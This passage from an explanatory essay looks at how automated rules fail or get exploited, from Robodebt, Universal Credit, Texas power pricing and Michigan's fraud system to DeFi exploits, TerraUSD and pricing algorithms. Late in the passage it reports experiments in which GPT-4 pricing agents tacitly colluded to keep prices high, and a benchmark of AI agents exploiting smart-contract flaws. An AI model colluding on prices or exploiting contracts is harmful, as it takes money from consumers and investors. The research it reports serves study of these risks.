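The procedure made the bad proxy more harmful because it in effect asked people to disprove debts for which the department had no good evidence. The department asked people to explain the gap between the two sets of figures, and if they couldn't, it used the average. Some needed payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* reports that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or around 4,000 dollars each. The problem was public for most of this time. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016. Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to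 Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The government announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. In its later years the scheme was perhaps worse than an error, because officials continued it after many people had told them what was wrong.

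The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about 112 million dollars in 2022 to settle a class action. Members of the group later challenged it. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) says further evidence had led them to believe the settlement wasn't fair and reasonable. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another 475 million dollars in compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration. People who want an individual assessment of their losses can expect payment in mid-2028 at the earliest, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

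### Two paydays in one month

Real workers in Britain have had the same problem as the worker in the first section, whose July wage arrived on 29 June. Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, is calculated for monthly "assessment periods" that start on the day of the month when a person first claims. Danielle Johnson, who served lunches at a school, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. She earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. If the month ended on a weekend, her wage came early, so two wages fell into one period and none into the next.

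Parents like her could earn £192 a month, the "work allowance", before their benefit fell. Above that, they lost 63 pence for each pound.

| How the program counted two months' wages | Reduction in benefit |
|---|---|
| One wage in each period | 2 × 0.63 × (472 − 192) = £352.80 |
| Both wages in one period | 0.63 × (944 − 192) = £473.76 |

Each time this happened, she lost about £121 because one month's allowance went unused. It happened four times in 2018, so she lost about £484 that year, close to the £500 a year she estimated in court.

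The swings in payments from month to month did further damage. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, received over £900 for some periods and as little as £55 for others. She fell behind with her rent and relied on food banks. Universal Credit was supposed to encourage people to work and move into better jobs. Claire Woods instead turned down a promotion, then gave up her plan to work for the health service because it paid its staff on the last working day of the month. She took jobs at a livestock auction and a café that paid at other times.

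These women and Katie Stewart, a fourth claimant, took the government to court. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) suggests how the designers missed the problem. Participants in a January 2012 workshop had noted that weekends and bank holidays would change the dates of the department's own benefit payments, and estimated that this would affect 30 million payments a year. But the court found nothing in the documents to show that anyone had told the minister that employers would change paydays for the same reason. Officials had also discussed having the computer flag large changes in income for investigation, mainly to stop people from manipulating their pay, but the final scheme left this out.

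The government argued that a benefit for millions of people needs simple rules that a computer can apply. It said that changing the program would cost at least £7.35 million, and that staff would need an hour and a half to correct a case by hand. The court heard that 85,000 claimants might be affected, so correcting each case once would take about 127,500 hours.

A lower court had tried to solve the problem by reading the regulations as allowing officials to assign a wage to the month in which the claimant had earned it. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading because the regulations were written for automatic calculation from the amounts people received. The program had therefore applied them correctly, and checking its code against the text would have found no mistake. In the five steps from purpose to outcome, the fault was already in the written rule.

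The claimants still won. Because the problem was common, predictable and arbitrary, the court ruled that the minister's refusal to add an exception was irrational, a very hard test to meet in English law. Lady Justice Rose observed that the government had already made many amendments "without fatally upsetting the computer". Meers's article on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, takes its title from her remark.

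In October 2020 the government introduced legislation that let it move one of two monthly wages to a different assessment period, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. This didn't settle every past case. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a claimant had to appeal twice before a judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to remake them.

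### A low price in a blackout

In February 2021, the program that priced electricity in Texas followed its rules but at times produced prices far below what regulators intended. A winter storm had disabled almost half of the state's power plants just as people needed more heating. Early on 15 February, ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, began cutting off customers to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. The cuts reached about 20,000 MW and affected some 4 million consumers, according to S&P Global. Regulators had set the price for such a shortage at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, but at times the program produced a price of only about $1,200.

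The three power plants in the earlier example can together supply 150 MW. If customers want 160 MW, the regulators' shortage price of 5,000 dollars applies. Suppose the operator cuts off 40 MW of demand and holds 30 MW in reserve in case another plant fails. A program that counts only the remaining 120 MW of demand sets the price at 90 dollars, even though customers have been cut off because of a shortage.

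ERCOT's formula raised prices as reserves ran low. The Supreme Court of Texas explains in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024) that ERCOT had to hold some power back to keep the grid running. ERCOT believed that, because of these reserves, the formula was setting prices as if the blackouts were over. The level of reserves was normally a reasonable proxy for scarcity, but not while ERCOT was creating reserves by cutting off people's power. The pricing rules did account for some other emergency actions, according to the *2021 State of the Market Report* (2022) by Potomac Economics, the company that monitors the market for the state.

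On the evening of 15 February the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, ordered it to include the blackouts in the price. The commission reasoned that scarcity is greatest when customers have no power, so the price should be highest then, and it repeated this the next day in its *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021). ERCOT (2021) told traders on the night of the 15th that it would comply by adding the megawatts it had cut off back into the demand used for pricing, using a field meant for imports. In the example, this would raise demand from 120 MW back to 160 and restore the shortage price.

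It is less clear whether the higher price restored power sooner, because most of the offline plants had frozen equipment, other weather damage or no fuel, and operators could not have fixed these problems in a few hours at any price.

The commission also found a fault in a rule that was about to take effect, and suspended it in time. To protect customers, the rule lowered the maximum price for the rest of the year once generators had earned a certain amount. The lower maximum was 2,000 dollars or 50 times the price of gas, whichever was greater. Gas usually cost about 3 dollars per unit, and 50 times that is only 150, so the maximum would have been 2,000 dollars. During the storm gas rose above 400 dollars, which made the lower maximum more than 20,000 dollars. Whoever wrote the formula apparently had not considered gas prices above 180 dollars, where the lower maximum exceeds the original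 one.

### Sixteen billion dollars, or four?

ERCOT ended the last of the blackouts at 23:55 on 17 February but kept the price at 9,000 dollars until the morning of 19 February. In a letter of 4 March, quoted in Mayer Brown's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two-Step* (2021), the market monitor said these 32 extra hours had added 16 billion dollars to the market's costs.

Customers did not pay that figure, though people often cite it as if they had. A week later, Potomac Economics (2021) explained why they hadn't. Suppose a utility's customers use 100 megawatt-hours and its own plants produce 90. If the price is 8,000 dollars per megawatt-hour too high, the energy is overvalued by 800,000 dollars, but the utility buys only 10 megawatt-hours and overpays by 80,000 dollars. Many companies also had contracts that fixed their price in advance.

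After allowing for this, the monitor estimated that its recommended corrections would change what companies owed one another through ERCOT by $5.1 billion. About $0.9 billion of this came from a separate error, in which the price of reserve capacity had risen above $9,000. The other $4.2 billion or so came from ERCOT holding the price too long. That amount was mostly a transfer from buyers to sellers, and it leaves out contracts settled elsewhere.

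The monitor particularly criticized about 1 billion dollars of that sum. At a price of 9,000 dollars, owners of working plants wanted to produce more energy than anyone needed, and ERCOT's rules compensated them for the profit they missed. Buyers had to share the cost of this unproduced energy, and even a company that had bought all its power in advance could hardly protect itself.

Brattle's *Storm Uri Electric Disputes Lessons Learned from the Winter Storm* (2024) describes expert testimony for the generating company Calpine that the extreme prices during the storm followed from the market's design and the risk of catastrophe, and may have understated what electricity was worth to people without it. Calpine had an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is strong for the days when millions had no power. It is weaker for 18 February, because London Economics International calculated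 in a filing that the ordinary rules would have produced an average price below 1,000 dollars that day.

ERCOT was still in a declared emergency and wanted plants to stay available. The monitor accepted that plant owners might have understood this as an instruction to keep running. It suggested correcting the price and compensating only the owners whose revenue then didn't cover their operating costs. This would probably have kept the plants available for much less money.

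The commission declined to change the prices afterwards. By then traders had settled other contracts based on the 9,000-dollar price, so a correction would have created new losers. The Supreme Court upheld the commission's orders in 2024. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the ruling means the regulators could have recalculated the bills but didn't have to. All three commissioners resigned after the storm. The maximum price is now 5,000 dollars.

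Prices stayed high for the extra hours because people did not follow ERCOT's notice, not because of the repaired formula. Under the notice, the adjustment was to equal the number of megawatts ERCOT was cutting off. That number was zero from midnight on 17 February, so the price would have fallen automatically if people had followed the notice.

### Silence as proof of fraud

In Michigan the main fault was a presumption of guilt. From October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to compare what claimants had reported with employers' wage records. If the two differed, MiDAS could send the claimant an online questionnaire. Claimants who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any official reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages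 and tax refunds.

Averaging again caused part of the problem. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks of that quarter, so a person who had worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden income. Many questionnaires also went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

Suppose the system flags 1,000 people, of whom 100 have committed fraud. Half of each group never see the questionnaire, and everyone else replies. Among the 500 who don't reply, 50 are guilty and 450 are innocent. The proportion of guilty people is 10%, the same as before the questionnaire, so silence provides no information about guilt. A program that treats silence as an admission is wrong about 450 of the 500 people.

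The real error rate was similar. After lawsuits and critical audits, the agency reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 93% of them. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 such cases were wrong. These are percentages of accusations, not of all claims, and they don't measure how much fraud the system missed. The agency had stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. It later refunded money to people it had wrongly accused, some of whom had gone bankrupt in the meantime, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

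### Would officials have done better?

Michigan's 2017 review allows a rough comparison, because it also covered about 22,600 cases in which staff had played some part. In those cases, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, which is much better than the 85% for fully automated cases but still a terrible record for accusing people of fraud. The comparison isn't a fair experiment, because staff may have received different kinds of cases. They also worked with the same system's data, so their errors don't show how well they would have done without it.

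In Britain a conscientious clerk might have made the same decisions as the computer, since the regulations told her to count both wages. Lord Justice Underhill noted in the Johnson case that any workable benefits system may need rigid rules, whether or not a computer applies them. Officials sometimes found a way around the problem. Some claimants risked a further cut because they seemed to have earned nothing in a month, and the department arranged for them to avoid it when advisers raised the issue. But this helped only people who had an adviser or knew how to complain. In Texas, people noticed within a day that the price was wrong and corrected it, but then kept the correction in place for too long.

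The clearest advantage of using officials in the Australian case may have been their cost, which would discourage an agency from pursuing unlikely debts. Suppose an official spends $200 worth of time investigating a possible $1,000 debt. The agency gains only if the debt has more than a 20% chance of being real. If an automatic letter costs $2, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and the agency can profit from sending letters to many people who almost certainly owe nothing. The hours these people spend searching for payslips don't appear in its budget. An agency can avoid this by setting a minimum standard of evidence that doesn't depend on the cost of a letter.

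A program also repeats its mistake in every similar case. Imagine that 100 clerks each handle 100 people who are paid at the end of the month, and that ten clerks count early wages in the wrong period. A thousand people lose money while 9,000 in the same position don't, and eventually somebody will compare two letters and notice the difference. If a program makes the mistake, all 10,000 lose money, and comparing their letters won't reveal it. Anyone who complains may be told that the calculation is correct, because running the program again gives the same result. Unusually, Claire Woods could compare her payments with those of her sister, who also received Universal Credit. Her sister's assessment periods began on the 15th, and she never had the problem.

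Once an agency admits such an error, it is easier to repair because the software applied the same rule in every case. The agency can change the rule for everyone at once and search its records for the people affected, whereas the mistakes of ten careless clerks might take years to find. But the records show only the payments, not who missed the rent or turned down a job because of them. This is one reason individual assessments in the Robodebt settlement will take until at least 2028.

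## What happens when participants exploit an encoded rule or all react to it at once?

Britain's school lunch workers lost benefits because of paydays they hadn't chosen, and few had any reason to study the regulations beforehand. But traders and pricing departments study the rules that affect them and change their behaviour to profit from them. This can make a rule fail even though it suited the people its designers had in mind.

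### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law, as people now know it, is the broader claim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose a ministry pays training schools according to the share of their students who find a job within six months. At first the share is a reasonable measure of good teaching. Then one school raises its share by turning away older applicants, and another by hiring its own graduates for a week, though neither teaches any better than before.

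The harm from gaming a measure depends on how far the measure can drift from the goal. Suppose honest schools place between 50% and 70% of their students. If tricks can add at most 2 points, a school that reports 71% must really place at least 69%, and the ministry can still learn something from the ranking. If one school in a hundred can instead add 25 points, every school that reports more than 72% is using that trick, and a ministry that rewards only the top few schools rewards only schools that use it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more generally that when the gap between measure and goal can occasionally be huge, pushing harder on the measure may stop helping the goal (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or start to damage it (a "strong" one).

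Earlier proofs assumed that the gap between the measure and the goal was unrelated to the goal. This assumption fits economic rules poorly, because people create the gap deliberately and a bad school has more reason to do so than a good one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that the kind of Goodhart effect stays the same as long as extreme values of both the gap and the goal are rare.

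Public, automatic rules are especially easy to exploit. An official can refuse an application that looks odd, but a program pays anyone who meets its conditions. If the code is public, people can also test thousands of strategies on their own computers before they risk any money. Secrecy offers some protection, and the French tax authority hid part of its code for this reason. But secrecy also stops honest taxpayers from checking their bills.

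### The fund that paid too often

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016. Investors bought tokens with about 12 million ether, then worth about 150 million dollars, and were supposed to vote on which projects to finance. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share.

On 17 June an attacker used this exit to take far more than their share. The contract sent out money before updating its record of the investor's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether, worth between 50 and 60 million dollars, left the fund.

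The fund's terms said that its code took precedence over any description in words, so it is hard to call the payments an error. There was no separate specification for the code to violate. But most people on the network regarded the payments as theft. The code kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, and the community used that time to agree on a change to Ethereum's own software. On 20 July, the change moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority objected that nobody should rewrite a blockchain's history and kept running the old software. Their version, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the transfer to the attacker was never reversed there.

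Finding such flaws used to take a skilled person, but AI agents can now find some of them. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the best agent in a February 2026 benchmark detected 45.6% of 120 known flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. It also finds that detection results are unstable.

### Lending against a false price

A contract with faultless code can still pay out on bad information. Suppose a little-traded token is worth 1 dollar and a man owns a million of them. He spends 2 million dollars buying more on the exchange where a lender's oracle gets its prices, which pushes the price to 10 dollars. The lending contract values his original million tokens at 10 million dollars and lets him borrow 6 million against them. He never repays, the price falls back to 1 dollar, and the lenders hold collateral worth a sixth of the debt.

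In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used roughly this method to take about 110 million dollars from a platform called Mango Markets, and publicly described it as a profitable trading strategy. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict a year later, partly for lack of evidence that he had told the platform anything false. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain data, estimated that 41 attacks on oracles cost lending contracts and similar programs roughly 400 million dollars in 2022.

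Attackers don't always need much money of their own. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the risks of dollar-linked tokens, notes that a price shock can occur within a single transaction and that flash loans can amplify it. The borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within the same transaction, so the lender doesn't ask for collateral.

An oracle can also fail when nobody attacks it. On 27 July 2026, the price feed for a contract that tracks the shares of SK Hynix, a Korean chipmaker, dropped from $1,131.40 to $890.14 within a minute. *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (Allium Research, 2026) attributes the drop to a technical fault. The exchange, Hyperliquid, sold off $59 million of traders' positions because its program could not distinguish a broken feed from a real fall in the price.

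### TerraUSD: a promise payable in Luna

TerraUSD, a token meant to stay at one dollar, collapsed without anyone needing to cheat. No dollars backed it. Its rule let anyone swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of another token, Luna, or make the opposite swap. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for Luna, sell the Luna for a dollar and keep 2 cents. Such purchases would push the price of TerraUSD back up.

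The swap always issued Luna worth a dollar, so the number of Luna depended on their price.

| Price of Luna | Luna issued for one TerraUSD | Luna issued for a billion TerraUSD |
|---|---|---|
| 80 dollars | 0.0125 | 12.5 million |
| 10 dollars | 0.1 | 100 million |
| 1 dollar | 1 | 1 billion |
| 10 cents | 10 | 10 billion |

Suppose 300 million Luna exist and investors are willing to hold 6 billion dollars' worth in total, so each Luna is worth 20 dollars. If people redeem a billion TerraUSD, the rule creates 50 million new Luna, and the price drops to about 17.14 dollars. Redeeming the next billion therefore creates about 58 million, and the price drops to about 14.69 dollars. Anyone who sees this coming will want to sell before the others do, so the total that investors are willing to hold shrinks as well. If it falls to 1 billion dollars, redeeming another billion TerraUSD doubles the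 number of Luna in existence.

A large redemption doesn't have to start this spiral. Liu, Makarov and Schoar point out in *Anatomy of a Run* that investors who understood TerraUSD as a claim on Luna would already have factored such redemptions into Luna's price. But Luna's total value would have to be enough to cover the claims, and by May 2022 this was in doubt.

People held TerraUSD largely because a lending program called Anchor paid 19.5% interest on it. The company behind Terra subsidised this rate, and by April the subsidy had reached 6 million dollars a day. Terra's users voted to lower the rate gradually from 1 May. Luna had been falling since it peaked at about 119 dollars on 5 April.

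Liu and colleagues used transaction records to reconstruct what followed. On 7 May two large accounts withdrew 375 million TerraUSD from Anchor, and TerraUSD's price began to fall. Other large holders could see the withdrawals on the blockchain and withdrew too. Withdrawals accelerated late on 9 May, around the time when all the Luna were worth no more than all the TerraUSD, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May it was below 20 cents. That week, people swapped $4.65 billion of TerraUSD into Luna. According to *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022), the rule created trillions of Luna during the collapse.

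The losses fell mainly on people with less money. Wealthier and more experienced investors left first and withdrew most of what they had. Smaller holders left later, and some bought TerraUSD on 9 and 10 May, when the price seemed to be settling below a dollar. Everyone had access to the same public records, but the records helped only people who could read them and act within hours.

### Ten minutes in October

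The crypto market had a larger accident on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs. Blockworks, a crypto news company, cites a count of $19.2 billion in forced sales that day, by far the most on record. The law firm Seward & Kissel says at least 1.6 million accounts were affected.

Most of these people held perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no end date. With 1,000 dollars of collateral, a trader can bet 10,000 dollars on the price of ether going up. For every such bet, somebody else has bet the same amount on the price going down. If ether falls by 9%, the exchange sells the first trader's position while she still has 100 dollars left. But if it falls by 12% before the exchange can find a buyer, she has lost 1,200 dollars, which is owed to the trader on the other side, and she can pay only 1,000.

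Exchanges keep insurance funds for such gaps. When the fund runs out or buyers disappear, a program forcibly closes the winner's position at a price the exchange can afford, a process called automatic deleveraging. In the example, the program would close the winner's bet at a fall of 10%, so she would receive 1,000 dollars instead of 1,200. Losing the position itself may hurt her more. An investor who owns ether and has bet against it to protect herself would lose that protection in the middle of a crash.

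Most exchanges choose whose position to close by ranking traders on their percentage profit multiplied by their leverage (the size of a position relative to the trader's own money in the account) and starting with the highest score. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, studied the effects of this rule on Hyperliquid, whose records are public. The program closed 2.1 billion dollars of positions across 19,337 accounts in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that it took between 45.0 and 51.7 million dollars more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover the losers' unpaid debts. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. After public criticism, Chitra corrected an earlier version that had counted the traders' collateral as well as their profits.

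Some of the winners may have benefited from having their positions closed. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Jia and others, which found that the program closed bets on falling prices near the day's lowest prices, so many of those traders kept gains they might have lost in the rebound. The program closed positions in several waves, and results varied between traders. These findings don't contradict Chitra, who measured what the exchange needed to take at the time, but they make it harder to say who lost money in the end.

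Campbell and colleagues also tested a different rule. Suppose three traders have 100 dollars each in their accounts and positions of 1,000, 600 and 200 dollars, and the exchange has to close 1,000 dollars in total. A queue that starts with the first trader closes her whole position and none of the others'. The rule they tested closes 700 dollars of hers and 300 of the second trader's, so that no position is more than three times the money in the trader's account. These traders have been winning, so they endanger the exchange only if prices reverse and they lose more than they have in their accounts. When each trader bets on a single asset, this rule minimises the exchange's expected loss from such a reversal.

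They applied a version for traders with several assets to the first wave of 10 October. Hyperliquid had closed many accounts completely, with little regard to how risky they were, and achieved about a third of the possible reduction in risk. Their version would have achieved 90% and took under four seconds to calculate. The best possible allocation took about 32 hours to calculate, which is too slow for a crash. The improvement was only about 1% of the exchange's total expected loss, because most of the risk came from positions that no rule could have removed.

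The alternative would also have concentrated the closures, with a single trader bearing 40% of them rather than the actual 11%. Chitra thinks it fairest to reduce every winner's profit by the same proportion. He also proves that no rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once. The choice between these rules, like the choice among welfare formulas, therefore depends on a judgement about who should bear a loss.

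### Programs that learn not to compete

When two firms compete, each has a reason to undercut the other's price. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested whether simple learning programs would do so in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two programs set prices for similar products that each cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

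| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

(The profits assume that up to 100 customers buy in each period.)

At 1.92 each firm could gain by cutting its price, so high prices last only if a cut has consequences. The programs were given no information about this. Each kept a table of how well every price had worked given the previous period's prices, and updated it by trial and error. On average they earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn, which left each with about 32. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with its own cut, and both then raised their prices again over several periods. The share of extra profit fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

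The pricing programs in these simulations reached high prices with no way to communicate and no instructions to cooperate. But they took 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. A competitor could also learn how such a program reacts and exploit it. Some economists, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, add that the high prices may partly be mistakes, because a program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. If so, better programs might compete harder.

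Evidence from real prices is scarcer. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each one adjusted its prices. In their 2020 working paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by 9% after adopting the software, while stations without any did not. Where two stations shared a market, margins didn't change if only one had adopted, but rose by 28% if both had, for example from 8 cents a litre to about 10. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the programs were learning. The researchers couldn't see what the software did, so they could show that competition weakened but not how.

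The objection about training time doesn't apply to language models, which can start setting prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They ran 42 simulations of 300 periods each. In half, they told the models again not to do anything to undermine profits. In the other half, they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions but higher under the first, where the firms earned close to monopoly profits. In some runs the firms charged even more than a monopolist would, which lowers their profits and suggests the models weren't always colluding skilfully.

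The models also wrote notes to themselves, and those with the first version of the instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about the danger of a price war, and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that, in this market, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a better model, and for firms that use different pricing programs.

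In a second experiment, the models chose how much of several products to sell instead of what to charge. According to *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they divided the market between them. Both experiments use a few firms in an artificial market that no new firms enter, whereas high prices in a real market would attract new competitors.

### RealPage and the law

American competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices but lets them charge high ones. Firms whose programs separately learn to avoid price cuts may therefore break no law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. In the best-known court case about pricing software, the firms shared a program and gave it their private data, which is easier to prosecute.

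RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said the software let landlords compete less and raise rents by using sensitive information they would normally hide from one another. The parties announced a settlement in November 2025, under which RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

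The settlement mainly restricts RealPage's use of data. The company may no longer use competitors' private information to recommend a rent, or train its models on active leases. PYMNTS, a financial news site, adds that RealPage's models may not analyse areas smaller than a state, that the company must remove features that stopped rents from falling, and that a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). News reports differ on how much of the litigation this ended. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the deal includes the states that had joined the suit, whereas the local station WSOC-TV described North Carolina's case as still active.

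The landlords settled separately. According to Fowler (2026), in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, the court approved a deal with Greystar in March. Greystar had also agreed to pay 50 million dollars to settle a class action by tenants. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reported a final judgment covering LivCor by 1 July.

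Two states have passed their own laws. In late 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars firms in any industry from using a shared pricing program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from pressuring others to adopt its prices. Because both laws target programs that several firms share, they probably wouldn't cover a petrol station that buys its own software and lets it learn from a nearby competitor's posted prices.

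### Pauses, limits and hostile tests

A pause gives people time to work out what has happened. The best example is the weeks when The DAO's attacker couldn't spend the ether, although nobody had designed that delay for this purpose. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after a large fall, and the consultancy FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* contrasts such safeguards with the inconsistent practices of crypto exchanges. But a pause also stops people from trading when they need to. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made. According to Campbell and colleagues, legal challenges and lasting damage to confidence in the market followed. A pause can also come too late, as when Terra's operators halted their blockchain on 13 May, with little value left to protect.

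The effect of a pause depends on what it delays. Delaying one unusual withdrawal from a fund does little harm to the other investors. But if depositors know that a program will stop all withdrawals once enough people have withdrawn, they have a reason to withdraw early, so the pause may help cause a run.

Limits have the same weakness. Terra limited redemptions with a swap fee that was normally 0.5% but rose automatically when many people redeemed at once. Kurovskiy and Rostova (2023), in *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail*, found that the fee reached 60% during the collapse. At that fee, a trader who swapped one TerraUSD received only 40 cents' worth of Luna, so traders had no reason to pay more than 40 cents for a TerraUSD and stopped making the purchases that should have restored its price. Terra removed the limit on 12 May, but the price still didn't recover. By then Luna's price was moving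 so fast that the oracle's figure differed from the market's by up to 70%, and traders couldn't know how much their Luna would be worth by the time they sold it. The limit made the first days worse, though removing it earlier would also have let the rule issue Luna faster.

Lenders can limit the damage from a false price by using an average over the past hour. An attacker then has to keep the price up for much longer, which costs more. But the average also lags in a real crash. If ether falls from 2,000 dollars to 1,200 within a minute, the average half an hour later is still 1,600. The borrower with 10 ether and a debt of 12,000 dollars reaches her threshold at 1,500, so the contract would not yet liquidate her loan, although her collateral would be worth only as much as her debt.

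Varied rules keep everyone from reacting at the same moment. If a thousand identical loans reach their threshold when ether falls to 1,500 dollars, the contract offers all their collateral for sale at once. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 1,400 and 1,600 dollars, it sells the collateral from about five loans for each dollar the price falls. Borrowers with a threshold of 1,600 could reasonably complain about losing their ether in a dip when others kept theirs, unless they had chosen that threshold in return for a lower interest rate. Variety seems less effective against high prices, since the language models in Fish and colleagues' experiments kept prices high even when the firms used different programs.

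Testing by adversaries means paying people to break a rule before anyone depends on it. For smart contracts, this usually involves audits and rewards for reporting flaws. A clean audit doesn't guarantee that the code is safe, since a security firm had reviewed The DAO's code before the sale. Testers also need to check what happens when thousands of people use the rule as intended, because a search for coding errors would not have found a fault in Terra's swap. A competition authority could likewise run copies of a pricing program against each other in an artificial market to see whether prices stay high. It would have to repeat the test whenever the firm changed the program's instructions, since a sentence or two made a large difference to GPT-4's behavior.

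Terra had already been tested in May 2021, when TerraUSD slipped below a dollar while Luna's total value was close to that of the tokens it backed. According to Liu and colleagues, the company made nearly all the swaps and apparently kept the Luna, while American regulators allege that a trading firm restored the price by buying TerraUSD. Ordinary holders knew about neither and seem to have taken the recovery as a sign that the system was stable.

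## Who answers for an encoded rule, and who can change it?

If a trading firm rescued TerraUSD in May 2021, as American regulators allege, somebody had a power over the currency that its published rules didn't mention. Holders could read every line of the code and still not know who was keeping the price up. To find out who controls an encoded rule, one has to look for four separate powers:

- **Writing the rule** means deciding what it is for and how it works.
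- **Setting its parameters** means choosing the numbers in it, such as a threshold or a rate.
- **Overriding it** means suspending or changing what it does, as a named person or body.
- **Appealing against it** means getting somebody other than the operator to check a result and correct it.

Parliament writes the rule for the wage supplement, and a minister might raise the 200-euro allowance. The head of the agency could suspend the program when she learns about the early paydays, and a tribunal could hear the worker's complaint. The official who defined "monthly earnings" as wages received during the month also wrote part of the rule, although nobody had given him that power.

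| System | Writes the rule | Sets parameters | Can override | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | Parliament and the minister | The minister | The minister, through new regulations | Tribunals and courts |
| Texas electricity prices | ERCOT and the commission | The commission | The commission | State courts |
| A typical lending contract | Its developers | Token holders | Whoever has the upgrade keys, if anyone | Nobody within the system |

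The three Texas commissioners held three of the four powers during the 2021 storm, but everybody knew they had ordered the 9,000-dollar price, and all three resigned. Whoever controls a rule is harder to hold to account when people can't see who it is. Suppose a city ranks families for public housing by overcrowding and waiting time. The council publishes both criteria, but a contractor decides that a missing bedroom is worth ten points and a year of waiting is worth one. A family that has enough bedrooms and has waited nine years then ranks below one that lacks a bedroom and applied yesterday. The councillors blame the program, the contractor says it followed the council's criteria, and the family can appeal only if its points were added up wrongly.

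Appeals also achieve little if the operator can ignore what they reveal. The department that ran Robodebt kept averaging incomes after tribunals had rejected the method in individual cases.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to a Reuters report of 11 September in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders and help make them "100% free of corruption". It had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services.

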